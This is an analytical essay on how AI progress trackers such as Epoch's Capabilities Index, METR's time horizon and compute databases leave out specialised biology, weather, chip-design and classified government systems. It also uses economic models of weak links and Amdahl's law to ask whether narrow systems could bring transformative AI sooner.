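# Specialised Scientific and Government AI Systems Outside General-Purpose Progress Trackers

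## What general-purpose trackers measure and which systems they leave out

A specialised, or narrow, AI system works in one domain, such as protein structure or weather. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence and cannot process a tax question or a request for a poem. A general-purpose model can attempt tasks in many domains. Nearly all such models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text. One of the newest is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026.

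Public trackers of AI progress, meaning datasets, indices or charts that follow it over time, concentrate on general-purpose models. The most influential come from two research non-profits, Epoch AI and METR. The charts that people share rarely include protein predictors, weather models, software for laying out computer chips, or the AI used inside defence and intelligence agencies. How much this omission matters depends on how people use the charts, and the most consequential use is forecasting.

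### Timelines, and why forecasters lean on trackers

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that this level varies between forecasters. One may forecast when a system will automate AI research from end to end, and another when a system will do every digital task. Transformative AI is instead defined by its effect on the world, which must be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A weather model will never automate AI research by itself, but the definition of transformative AI does not require the system to be general.

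Forecasters estimate when future AI capabilities will arrive by finding a quantity that rises steadily and extrapolating it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made on 14 January 2026 of how long a software task the best model would be able to complete by the end of the year, measured in hours of skilled human work. The record was then about five hours, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which could complete tasks of that length roughly half the time. Records had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because growth might recently have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached around 12 hours, and by 5 March she was calling her forecasts much too conservative.

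Her method used one series and one growth rate, so a system missing from the chart could not have changed the forecast, however capable it was.

Other forecasters rely on the same series. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the chart's influence. METR (2026) noted in January that the output of the group's forecasting model is highly sensitive to exactly how far future growth will outpace an exponential, on which there is little data.

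### Three kinds of tracker

A capability index condenses many tests into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, and it combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI treats each benchmark as having a difficulty and a slope, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, roughly:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ECI − difficulty)))

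A good result on a hard benchmark raises a model's ECI more than the same result on an easy one. The units are arbitrary and the scale has no maximum. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from the 169 of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Ten days after Fable's release, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

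Task length is easier to picture than an abstract score. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a logistic curve of success against human duration, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours or that it can do half of all tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

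The latest estimates are uncertain because the models have become too capable for the test. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new plot adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

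Epoch AI's ECI and METR's time horizon show similar rates of recent progress. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Together, these figures imply a doubling about every four months, the same pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's chart. But that pace fits only the recent models. From 2019 through 2025, by Cotra's account, the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both trackers mostly follow the same companies' language models.

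Compute databases record training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) covers more than two thousand systems and labels as frontier models those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Epoch's newest headline compute figure concerns the supply of chips, not individual training runs. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Any system that learns from data uses training compute, so these databases are the only kind of tracker on which AlphaFold and GPT-5 can be compared.

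Critics doubt the trackers even for the models they cover. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on these charts greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can handle in practice. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the task length at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the dates forecast from the charts are too early. Leaving systems out of the charts would, if anything, make those dates too late, and the two errors need not cancel.

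### Four families of system

Biology models learn from measurements of living things. AlphaFold trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, begun in 1971, of measured protein structures. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learns patterns in DNA, helps predict which mutations might cause illness and can write new DNA sequences. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Evo 2's final training run cost about $10 million and used 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools, though largely for tasks such as reading the literature, writing and coding.

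Google DeepMind trained its weather forecasting model GenCast on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that merges observations with a physics-based model. IFP reports that GenCast beats conventional forecasting models on a wide range of metrics while running faster and at lower cost, and that its training probably cost about $10,000. Evo 2 cost roughly a thousand times as much. Specialised systems vary widely in scale, so a tracker that catches the expensive ones may still miss the cheap ones.

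Chip-design tools help engineers lay out and check circuits, for instance by placing each block of a processor on the silicon. They are of particular interest because other AI systems run on the chips they help design.

Government and defence AI is a looser category because its systems share an owner rather than a technique. Some of the work is public, such as the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims to build AI platforms for scientific discovery, national security and energy technology. Other systems run on classified networks, which are government computer networks cleared for secret information. The Pentagon calls its two highest cloud levels Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. A system on such a network may be a general-purpose model, but it belongs with the specialised systems here because outsiders cannot run METR's tasks or Epoch's benchmarks on it and publish the results.

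### Four ways to be missed

A system can be in a tracker's database but missing from the chart that people see. Epoch's collection includes biology models from its survey of AI for biology, but those that meet none of its thresholds appear only when a user asks for all models. GenCast shows how far below a threshold a good specialised system can fall. According to IFP, it trained for five days on 32 of Google's fifth-generation AI chips. Google rates the faster version of that chip at roughly 4.6 × 10^14 operations a second, so 32 of them running at full speed for five days would perform about 6 × 10^21 operations. Epoch reserves its "large-scale" label for models that took at least 10^23, some sixteen times as many. Weather models rank low on a compute chart because they take little compute to train, and a reader could easily mistake that low rank for a lack of importance.

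Other systems have an entry but no score. AlphaFold 2 is in Epoch's database but cannot have an ECI score, because Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks and AlphaFold cannot answer questions in mathematics or programming. It cannot attempt METR's tasks either. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite great ability in their own domain. Its September 2026 table of scores consists of language models, and the closest to a specialist is DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model for writing code that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2023. It scores 95.6, below the 106.3 of Qwen-7B, a general model about a fifth of its size. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the comparison proves little, but it fits Epoch's warning. Coverage is also thinner for lower-scoring models because, as Epoch explained when it introduced the index, its staff put frontier models first.

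Some systems have no entry at all. For example, a semiconductor company might train a layout tool for its own engineers and publish nothing about it, simply because it has no reason to. Outsiders could not run the tool or find its training compute in a paper, so a database that depends on published material would have nothing to record. Epoch's list cannot be complete, and Epoch invites readers to suggest missing models. METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a full record of the most capable models.

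Secrecy is the remaining reason trackers leave systems out, and the best-documented recent case comes from a company. In the autumn of 2026 METR investigated how far AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions. Zvi's summary of them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* is that capabilities are advancing at about twice their pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. From the public models alone, a reader could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Claude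 Mythos, but that argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, revised their timelines in response. The models were general-purpose, and Anthropic had given METR access and allowed it to say that redactions existed. An intelligence agency would not have to do either. The Anthropic case therefore shows that undisclosed systems can change a trend forecasters rely on, but it leaves open whether any government has such systems.

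The harm to a forecast differs greatly among these cases. Anyone can look up how accurate AlphaFold is, so a forecaster who takes the trouble loses nothing from its missing ECI score. An unpublished layout tool is harder to find out about, but it may only save its owner some engineering hours. A forecaster can overlook any number of systems like these, provided that none has a timeline-relevant capability, meaning one that, if known, should change a careful forecaster's date for transformative AI.

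## What the model databases record about specialised systems

Forecasters can judge whether an overlooked system matters only if someone has recorded it. The obvious place to look is Epoch AI's model database, which Epoch AI describes as the largest public one of its kind. It held 3,545 models in June 2026, and Epoch AI has since reported 3,731. Only 38% of those entries have an estimate of training compute, which determines a model's place on Epoch's best-known charts.

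### Rules of entry

Epoch AI includes a model in its database if the model learns from data instead of following a hand-written algorithm, someone has actually trained it, and reliable documentation shows that it exists and is relevant to machine learning. The model does not have to be general-purpose, so protein predictors and weather models qualify under the same criteria as chatbots.

Epoch also labels some models in its database "notable". A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations (Epoch's explorer page lists 1,000), a million monthly users, historical significance, state-of-the-art performance or an expensive training run. A run counts as expensive if it cost at least $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch's staff can add other models at their discretion.

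Specialised systems most naturally qualify through performance. Epoch normally wants a result on a recognised benchmark, one with 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a reputable peer-reviewed paper behind it. Some fields have no such benchmark. Google DeepMind compared its weather model GraphCast with other forecasting models on a weather database that is not a standalone benchmark, and Epoch accepted the comparison as convincing evidence. Epoch's rules therefore allow for unusual fields, provided that someone has published a comparison.

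Coverage is still better for general-purpose models. Epoch AI calls it most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 and 536 entries respectively, and thinks more specialised domains are probably worse covered. Prominent releases are usually added within days, but lesser ones can take months. Epoch also notes, in its projections of how many models will pass various compute thresholds, that models with less compute are less likely to be notable by its criteria or to have public documentation.

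Epoch applies the "frontier" label based on compute alone, including the compute of any earlier model that the new one builds on. On the page that gives the total of 3,731 models, the cut-off is the top five instead of the top ten, and 138 models count as frontier. For biology, the difference between five and ten hardly matters now.

### Best in its field, 34th by compute

In its 2026 report on biology models, Epoch AI estimates that the models it covers were trained with between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. It puts the cost of a training run at the top of that range in the high millions of dollars.

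A specialised model that used 10^24 FLOP and was the best at a task of genuine interest would enter the database as both large-scale, because it used ten times the 10^23 threshold, and notable, because of its performance. But Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that used at least 10^25 FLOP, so this model would rank 34th at best by compute and miss the frontier label under either version of the rule. To get the label, the laboratory would have to use more than ten times as much compute, whether or not this improved the model's predictions.

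The gap tends to widen. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the training compute of the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Specialised systems could even stop qualifying as notable on cost. A run that cost $8 million would no longer qualify once the most expensive model had cost more than $800 million.

Epoch flags three of the 368 models in its 2025 biology dataset as frontier models, meaning they were among the top ten by training compute when released. A chart of today's frontier models would leave out any biology model trained at the scales Epoch has recorded so far, including the best ones.

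### Why a protein predictor has no score

Epoch AI's benchmark data covers more than 40 evaluations, including MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and tests of mathematics and coding. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, cannot read the questions, so it has no scores on these tests. Epoch calculates a model's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by finding the value that makes its expected scores best match its observed ones. With no observed scores, every value fits equally well, so this method cannot give AlphaFold an ECI.

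Giving AlphaFold a zero on each test would place it far below the weakest chatbot, which would reflect its inability to use English but not its ability with proteins. Adding a protein benchmark would help only if some models had taken both that test and the others. Otherwise, Epoch could not tell whether a given score on the protein test was harder to reach than a given score in mathematics.

METR's time horizon cannot be calculated for a model that fails every software task, because there is no task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. *AI in 2030* quotes the malaria researcher Matthew Higgins, whose group had struggled for years to get the details of one protein until they combined their own model with AlphaFold's prediction. Judged by how long people spent on that problem, AlphaFold would have a horizon of years on its own task, yet it could not do a two-minute coding task. A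 time horizon is informative for language models because success on one task of a given length helps predict success on others, which is not the case for narrow systems.

### How fast biology models have grown

Compute is the only remaining measure for tracking specialised systems, and Epoch AI has tracked them most closely in biology. Its *Biology AI Models Documentation* describes a dataset, funded by the grant-maker Sentinel Bio, that held 368 models on 1 June 2025. Of these, 147 had compute estimates and 45 were notable. Epoch focused on historically relevant models and on significant releases from 2023 and 2024, and expects that some important models are missing.

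Developers in biology seldom report their training compute, so Epoch often has to estimate it. For DNABERT, a model of DNA, it used two methods. The developers reported about 25 days of training on eight Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics cards, which comes to 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP if the cards ran at 30% of their peak speed. Multiplying the model's size by the amount of data it processed gives 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Epoch recorded the geometric mean, about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two. Epoch's "confident" label allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" label allows for a factor of about 30.

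Villalobos and Atanasov, who announced the expanded dataset for Epoch in 2025, described rapid growth in training compute from 2017 to 2021 and a relative slowdown afterwards. Epoch AI's analysis of the slowdown uses a slightly different snapshot of the dataset, with 361 models and 163 compute estimates, and divides the models into two groups. Protein language models, such as ESM and ProGen, learn patterns from biological sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Specialised models, such as AlphaFold, predict particular properties of a protein. The largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised ones, so a single trend line would have combined two different trends.

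In each group, Epoch kept only the models in the running top four by compute, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. It then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time, letting the slope change at most once. The best-fitting change came in May 2021 for the language models and in May 2022 for the specialised ones. Since those dates, compute has grown by a factor of about 3.7 a year for the language models and 2.2 a year for the specialised ones.

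These figures depend on how many models Epoch keeps. The table gives yearly growth since the change in slope, with Epoch's interval in brackets.

| Models kept in each group | Protein language models | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 4.0x (2.0 to 7.5) | 2.3x (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Top 4 | 3.7x (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.2x (1.1 to 7.4) |
| Top 10 | 2.7x (0.7 to 8.3) | 4.3x (0.3 to 22) |

With ten models, the specialised group grows faster than the language models instead of more slowly, and both intervals extend below 1, which would mean that compute was shrinking. The date of the change is also uncertain, and for the specialised models it could lie anywhere from January 2020 to November 2022. It is even uncertain whether growth slowed at all. Epoch compared the broken line with a single exponential, using a standard measure that penalises extra complexity. The broken line did better in both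 groups, but each 90% interval for the difference includes zero.

At the top-four setting, both intervals also include the four- to fivefold yearly growth of the largest general models. The data are therefore consistent with biology models either falling steadily behind in compute or roughly keeping pace. Based on the central estimates, falling behind seems more likely to me, but 35 models are too few to settle the question.

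Epoch has a good reply to the worry that the slowdown comes from missing entries. Models with very large training runs tend to perform well and attract attention, so Epoch probably did not miss any far above the trend. This reply applies only to published models, not to a large model that a company trains in secret.

### The 2026 count

Epoch's 2026 report, again funded by Sentinel Bio, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The increase from 368 comes mostly from a change in method, so it is weak evidence of how fast the field is growing. Epoch relied mainly on a literature review for the earlier dataset. This time it searched three academic databases, which returned roughly 34,000 candidate papers, and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini screen the titles and abstracts. A second pass used the full texts. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash then extracted details such as each model's size, training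 data and safeguards. The count also includes research agents and frontier language models, so not every entry is a specialised system.

Epoch's staff reviewed 72 notable models by hand and used AI to annotate the other 1,124, though they also checked every entry that reported safeguards. The software could not retrieve 643 papers automatically. Staff downloaded 478 of these and excluded the other 165, which were available only for purchase.

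Models for protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of the database. About one model in five (253) adapts an existing one, and 58 of these build on ESM-2, a family of protein language models. A count of models therefore overstates the number of independent advances. Universities produced most of the models, though companies are far more prominent among the notable ones.

Epoch gives compute less weight here than in its other work, partly because the variety of designs makes compute hard to estimate, but mainly because Epoch thinks the availability and quality of data limit progress in biology more. This is a judgement, not a test result, but other sources give it some support. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts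 as it learns), outperformed one with 40 billion. A smaller model does not always need less training compute, so the comparison is only suggestive. *AI in 2030* quotes the US National Academies as saying that well-organised data in the life sciences are scarce, apart from genetic sequences and molecular structures.

If Epoch is right, a compute chart would give little warning of an advance in biology, because the advance could come from new measurements and a modest training run. Those with private data might be best placed to make one. Epoch says it has limited insight into the models that biotech and pharmaceutical companies develop in-house, so its database is weakest where private data are likely to matter most. I know of no evidence in these records that a drug company has a model far ahead of the published ones, but the records could not show it if one did.

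According to the report, only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguard against misuse, such as the design of a dangerous virus, and 2.5% have a documented risk assessment from before release. Among frontier language models, 95% have a safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the rest. The language models mostly filter requests and answers while the system is running. Biology models rarely do that and more often rely on safety training or on removing dangerous sequences from the training data, as Evo 2's developers did.

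Those comparisons rest on few cases, since 1.4% of the non-language models is only about 17. Epoch's manual check would have caught safeguards the software wrongly reported but not ones it missed, so the true share may be a little higher. A safeguard may also not work. If a developer removes virus sequences from the training data and then releases the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it run), someone else can train the missing skill back in.

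### Other trackers of science and biology

Stanford HAI's AI Index has a chapter on science and a separate chapter on medicine, which covers protein structure prediction and protein language models. The longest-running trend in the science chapter is the number of AI-related papers by natural scientists. They published about 80,150 in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, and AI's share of their output rose from below 1% in 2010 to 6.8%. Stanford HAI warns that the number of papers mentioning AI does not measure the quality of the discoveries.

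The chapter covers capabilities in tables of selected datasets, benchmarks and models. The tables show, for example, that astronomy got its first foundation model (a large model that others adapt to many tasks) in 2025, and that an AI system called Aardvark Weather replaced an entire forecasting pipeline. But the physics and chemistry benchmarks are too new to have results over several years, so forecasters have no series to extrapolate, which is the main thing METR's chart and the ECI provide for general models.

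RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built the Global Risk Index for the narrower purpose of finding biological AI tools that could be misused. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes a search that found 1,131 tools from 76 countries in eight categories, from viral vector design to experiment automation. The team cut these to 57 state-of-the-art tools and scored them on misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. More than half of the 57 had come out in the 18 months before the research.

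RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. Zakaria adds that over 60% of the tools in the highest category are open source. The index covers specialised biology far better than any general tracker, but it ranks tools by danger. An excellent model for designing drugs could rank low because it is hard to misuse, so the index is of little use for forecasting how fast biology is moving towards large economic effects.

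*AI in 2030* comes closest to a forecast for specialised systems. Google DeepMind, the developer of AlphaFold and GenCast, commissioned it, though the conclusions are the authors' own. For biology, Epoch took the best scores on a benchmark over time, rescaled them from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (a perfect score), and fitted an S-shaped curve. From this it expected that within a few years programs would solve PoseBusters, which tests whether they can predict how a small molecule binds to a protein. Epoch was much less sure about predicting whether two arbitrary proteins will interact, where current methods produce many false positives, and it called its illustration of progress there highly uncertain.

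According to the report, better predictions may be slow to turn into medicines. A new drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval, so the drugs approved in 2030 are probably in trials already. There is more to gain in the longer run, because AI could shorten the research that comes before trials. One study found a median of 28 years between the start of work on a new type of drug target and the first clinical trials.

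For weather, Epoch gives a timeline of milestones and expected developments instead of a fitted curve. It reports that AI methods already match or beat conventional ones for forecasts from hours to weeks ahead, and it expects the next gains to come from better estimates of uncertainty, especially for rare events such as hurricanes. It again sees data as the main obstacle, because many useful measurements are not collected systematically and others arrive too late for live forecasts.

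Epoch's method requires a public benchmark on which AI has already begun to improve, so it produces no projection for a field without one, however good that field's systems are.

### Military and classified systems

*AI in 2030* projects capabilities in software, mathematics, biology and weather, but has no chapter on defence. The RAND index covers only biology. Governments appear in RAND's plans mainly as customers. The new observatory will have a public website, but the more detailed assessments will go to trusted government audiences.

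Stanford HAI's full report has nine chapters, none of them devoted to defence or intelligence. Its science tables label some entries as government work, including NASA and IBM's space weather forecasting model Surya and the chemistry dataset OMol25, to which Los Alamos National Laboratory contributed. Los Alamos also designs nuclear weapons, but both entries are published research.

Epoch requires reliable documentation for each model, but it does not have to come from the developer. Epoch accepts the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine from the early 1950s that has no paper of its own, because other sources confirm that it existed. Epoch also estimated GPT-4's training compute partly from second-hand reporting. A classified model could therefore enter the database after a detailed and credible leak, or after its owner described it in public, but not while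 its existence remained secret.

The database would also make such an entry hard to find. Epoch's documentation for the biology dataset lists the types of organisation as industry, academia, research collectives, non-profits and mixtures of industry and academia, with no value for a government or an army. None of the eight subject domains is military either. The list of domains is evidently incomplete, since it also leaves out weather, and a military model could still appear under "vision" or "language". But no category would show a user how many defence systems Epoch had recorded. For that, the place to start is the inventories that governments publish.

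## How a narrow system could bring transformative AI closer: arguments and models

A specialised system should change a forecast of transformative AI only if it could hasten a change as large as the industrial revolution. It might do so by speeding up AI research, by speeding up science or the economy, by giving a state a decisive strategic capability, or by supplying a method that later works in general models. Even a complete list of specialised systems is not enough to identify which of them could have this effect.

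### Four routes

The argument about AI research rests on feedback, in which each improvement AI makes to AI produces a better tool for making the next one. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, divided this feedback into three loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or helps produce more chips. Forethought expects the software loop to run fastest, because new code does not need new factories. A narrow system could contribute to any of the three loops. For example, a chip-layout tool belongs to the design loop, and a program that finds faster ways to multiply matrices belongs to the software loop.

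Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that developers could automate AI research by combining many specialised services, each doing a bounded task, without building a single general agent. This argument applies less to any one narrow system than it may seem, because the services speed up research by covering most of the work together. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, likewise starts from a digital worker, which is much broader than a layout tool.

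Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2021 about a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA. He thought that something narrower than fully general AI could be enough to make this century the most important in history. But PASTA would automate essentially all the human work that research requires, so it is narrow only in its purpose. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) explain in *AI in Science* that a better way of producing ideas can raise the long-term growth rate, while a better way of producing goods may have only a limited effect on sustained growth. They would call a rise in growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

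Agrawal and colleagues also collect the views of people who run AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI might cut the time to design a drug from ten years to months or even weeks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts that powerful AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Agrawal and colleagues point out that chief executives benefit from optimism when they raise money. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at most 0.55% over ten years. He leaves out changes to science because he thinks large ones are unlikely within that time. Of these claims, Hassabis's is the closest to a claim about specialised systems.

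A system that does not contribute to research could still give a state a decisive capability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world, though he had far more general systems in mind. A system that could only locate a rival's nuclear submarines, but did so reliably, could upset the balance between nuclear powers. If the consequences were large enough, that system would count as transformative by itself, because transformative AI is defined by its effects.

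Such a capability could also delay general AI. It might lead a frightened rival to spend more on AI, but it might instead lead governments to restrict it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take the Trump administration's reaction to Claude Mythos as a reason to give political barriers more weight, since the administration had previously left AI companies largely alone. Mythos is a general model, but a narrow system with alarming abilities could provoke the same response.

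The remaining route is that work on narrow systems can produce methods that general systems later use. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in a 2017 paper on machine translation. Someone who tracked only general systems that year would have had little reason to notice it. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen again. A narrow system optimising for a benchmark might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, and that algorithm could then turn narrow progress into broad progress, even if the original system were useless for anything else.

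### What one fast step can save

The main objection is that research is a chain of tasks, and speeding up one leaves the others as slow as before. The Stanford economist Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desktop computers as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call such slow steps weak links, because they limit the whole process however fast the others become.

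A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a tool makes a share s of the work k times as fast. The rest of the work still takes 1 − s, and the faster part now takes s/k, so:

new time = (1 − s) + s/k

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a tool does 10% of the work 100 times as fast, the new time is 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.901 of the original, and the overall speed-up is 1.11x. A path to transformative AI that would have taken five years would then take about 4.5. An infinitely fast tool would save only about two more days, because nearly all the remaining time goes on work the tool does not do.

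The share of the work therefore matters much more than the speed of the tool. The table keeps k at 100 and changes s.

| Share of work sped up 100-fold | Overall speed-up | Time saved on a five-year path |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01x | 18 days |
| 10% | 1.11x | 6 months |
| 25% | 1.33x | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 1.98x | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 9.2x | 4.5 years |
| 99% | 50x | 4.9 years |

The time saved grows in proportion to s and reaches a full year when s is about 20%. A half-year change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary uncertainty in a five-year forecast. Even looking less than a year ahead, Cotra gave a range of 15 to 40 hours for the time horizon at the end of 2026, which spans nearly six months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. A change of a year or more should move the forecast, but a narrow tool would have to speed up at least a fifth of all the work on the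 path to save that much time.

The same formula applies to more ambitious claims. Amodei's prediction amounts to a tenfold speed-up of biology, which would require AI to greatly speed up at least 90% of the work, including the experiments. A tool that only predicts structures would produce a much smaller speed-up.

Half a year is also an upper estimate for the 10% case, for two reasons. If the tool arrives two years into the five, it can speed up only the remaining three, and the saving falls to under four months. If researchers have used the tool for years, as with AlphaFold 2, which came out in 2021, its benefit is already part of the trend that forecasters extrapolate, so adding it would count it twice.

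However, s is easy to underestimate. Suppose that one drug candidate in 100 works, and that a better predictor raises this to one in ten. The laboratory then needs about a tenth as many tests per success. The time that the avoided tests would have taken belongs in s, along with the time that the predictor saves directly. A narrow tool can therefore speed up a weak link without automating it, if its predictions are accurate enough for scientists to skip the tests.

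### How strong are the weak links?

The formula assumes that every step remains necessary. In practice, people can sometimes make up for doing less of an expensive task by doing more of a cheap one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this. When σ is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, and doing more of one cannot make up for doing less of another. When σ is 1 or more, no single task is essential.

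Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti work out what happens when some tasks become infinitely productive. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, those tasks stop constraining output, and the rest of the economy determines how much it can produce. If s is the share of total costs that those tasks accounted for, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

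At σ = 1/2 the exponent is 1 and the result is 1/(1 − s), which is also the limit of the speed-up formula as k grows. If the same expression governs research and s is 10%, an infinitely fast tool would shorten the five-year path by under three months at σ = 0.3 and by about 16 months at σ = 3/4.

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so at that value, automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by less than 1%. Doing the same for cognitive tasks that make up a third of GDP would raise it by about 18%. If σ were 0.75, the gain from automating those cognitive tasks would be 238%, so the estimate depends heavily on σ, which economists cannot observe directly.

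The evidence for a low σ comes from the whole economy. A meta-analysis of studies of substitution between capital and labour found a mean of 0.3, and more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper bounds because the estimates also include the effect of firms automating new tasks. The share of US business income paid to computers also fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, that share would have risen. Evidence for AI research is much thinner. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate how well researchers and experimental computing can replace each other, with inconclusive results.

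Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much US business productivity would have grown between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated in 1950 but had taken on no new ones. At least 87% of the growth would have disappeared. Most of the benefit came from machines taking on new kinds of task, which a system confined to one domain cannot do by getting better at that domain.

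The 87% figure is fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". Their estimate ranges from 57% to 134% across the values of σ they try. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the measured gap between how much machines and people improve each year falls from 3.6 percentage points in machines' favour to 0.1. The logic of weak links would still hold, but the historical evidence for it would be much weaker.

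In their simulations, which start in 2020, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who attended a talk by Charles Jones, gives the fastest scenario's growth rate in 2040 as 13% but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones does. The blogger and Jones disagree about how soon AI will take over most tasks, but both could accept that a system limited to a few tasks would add little to growth.

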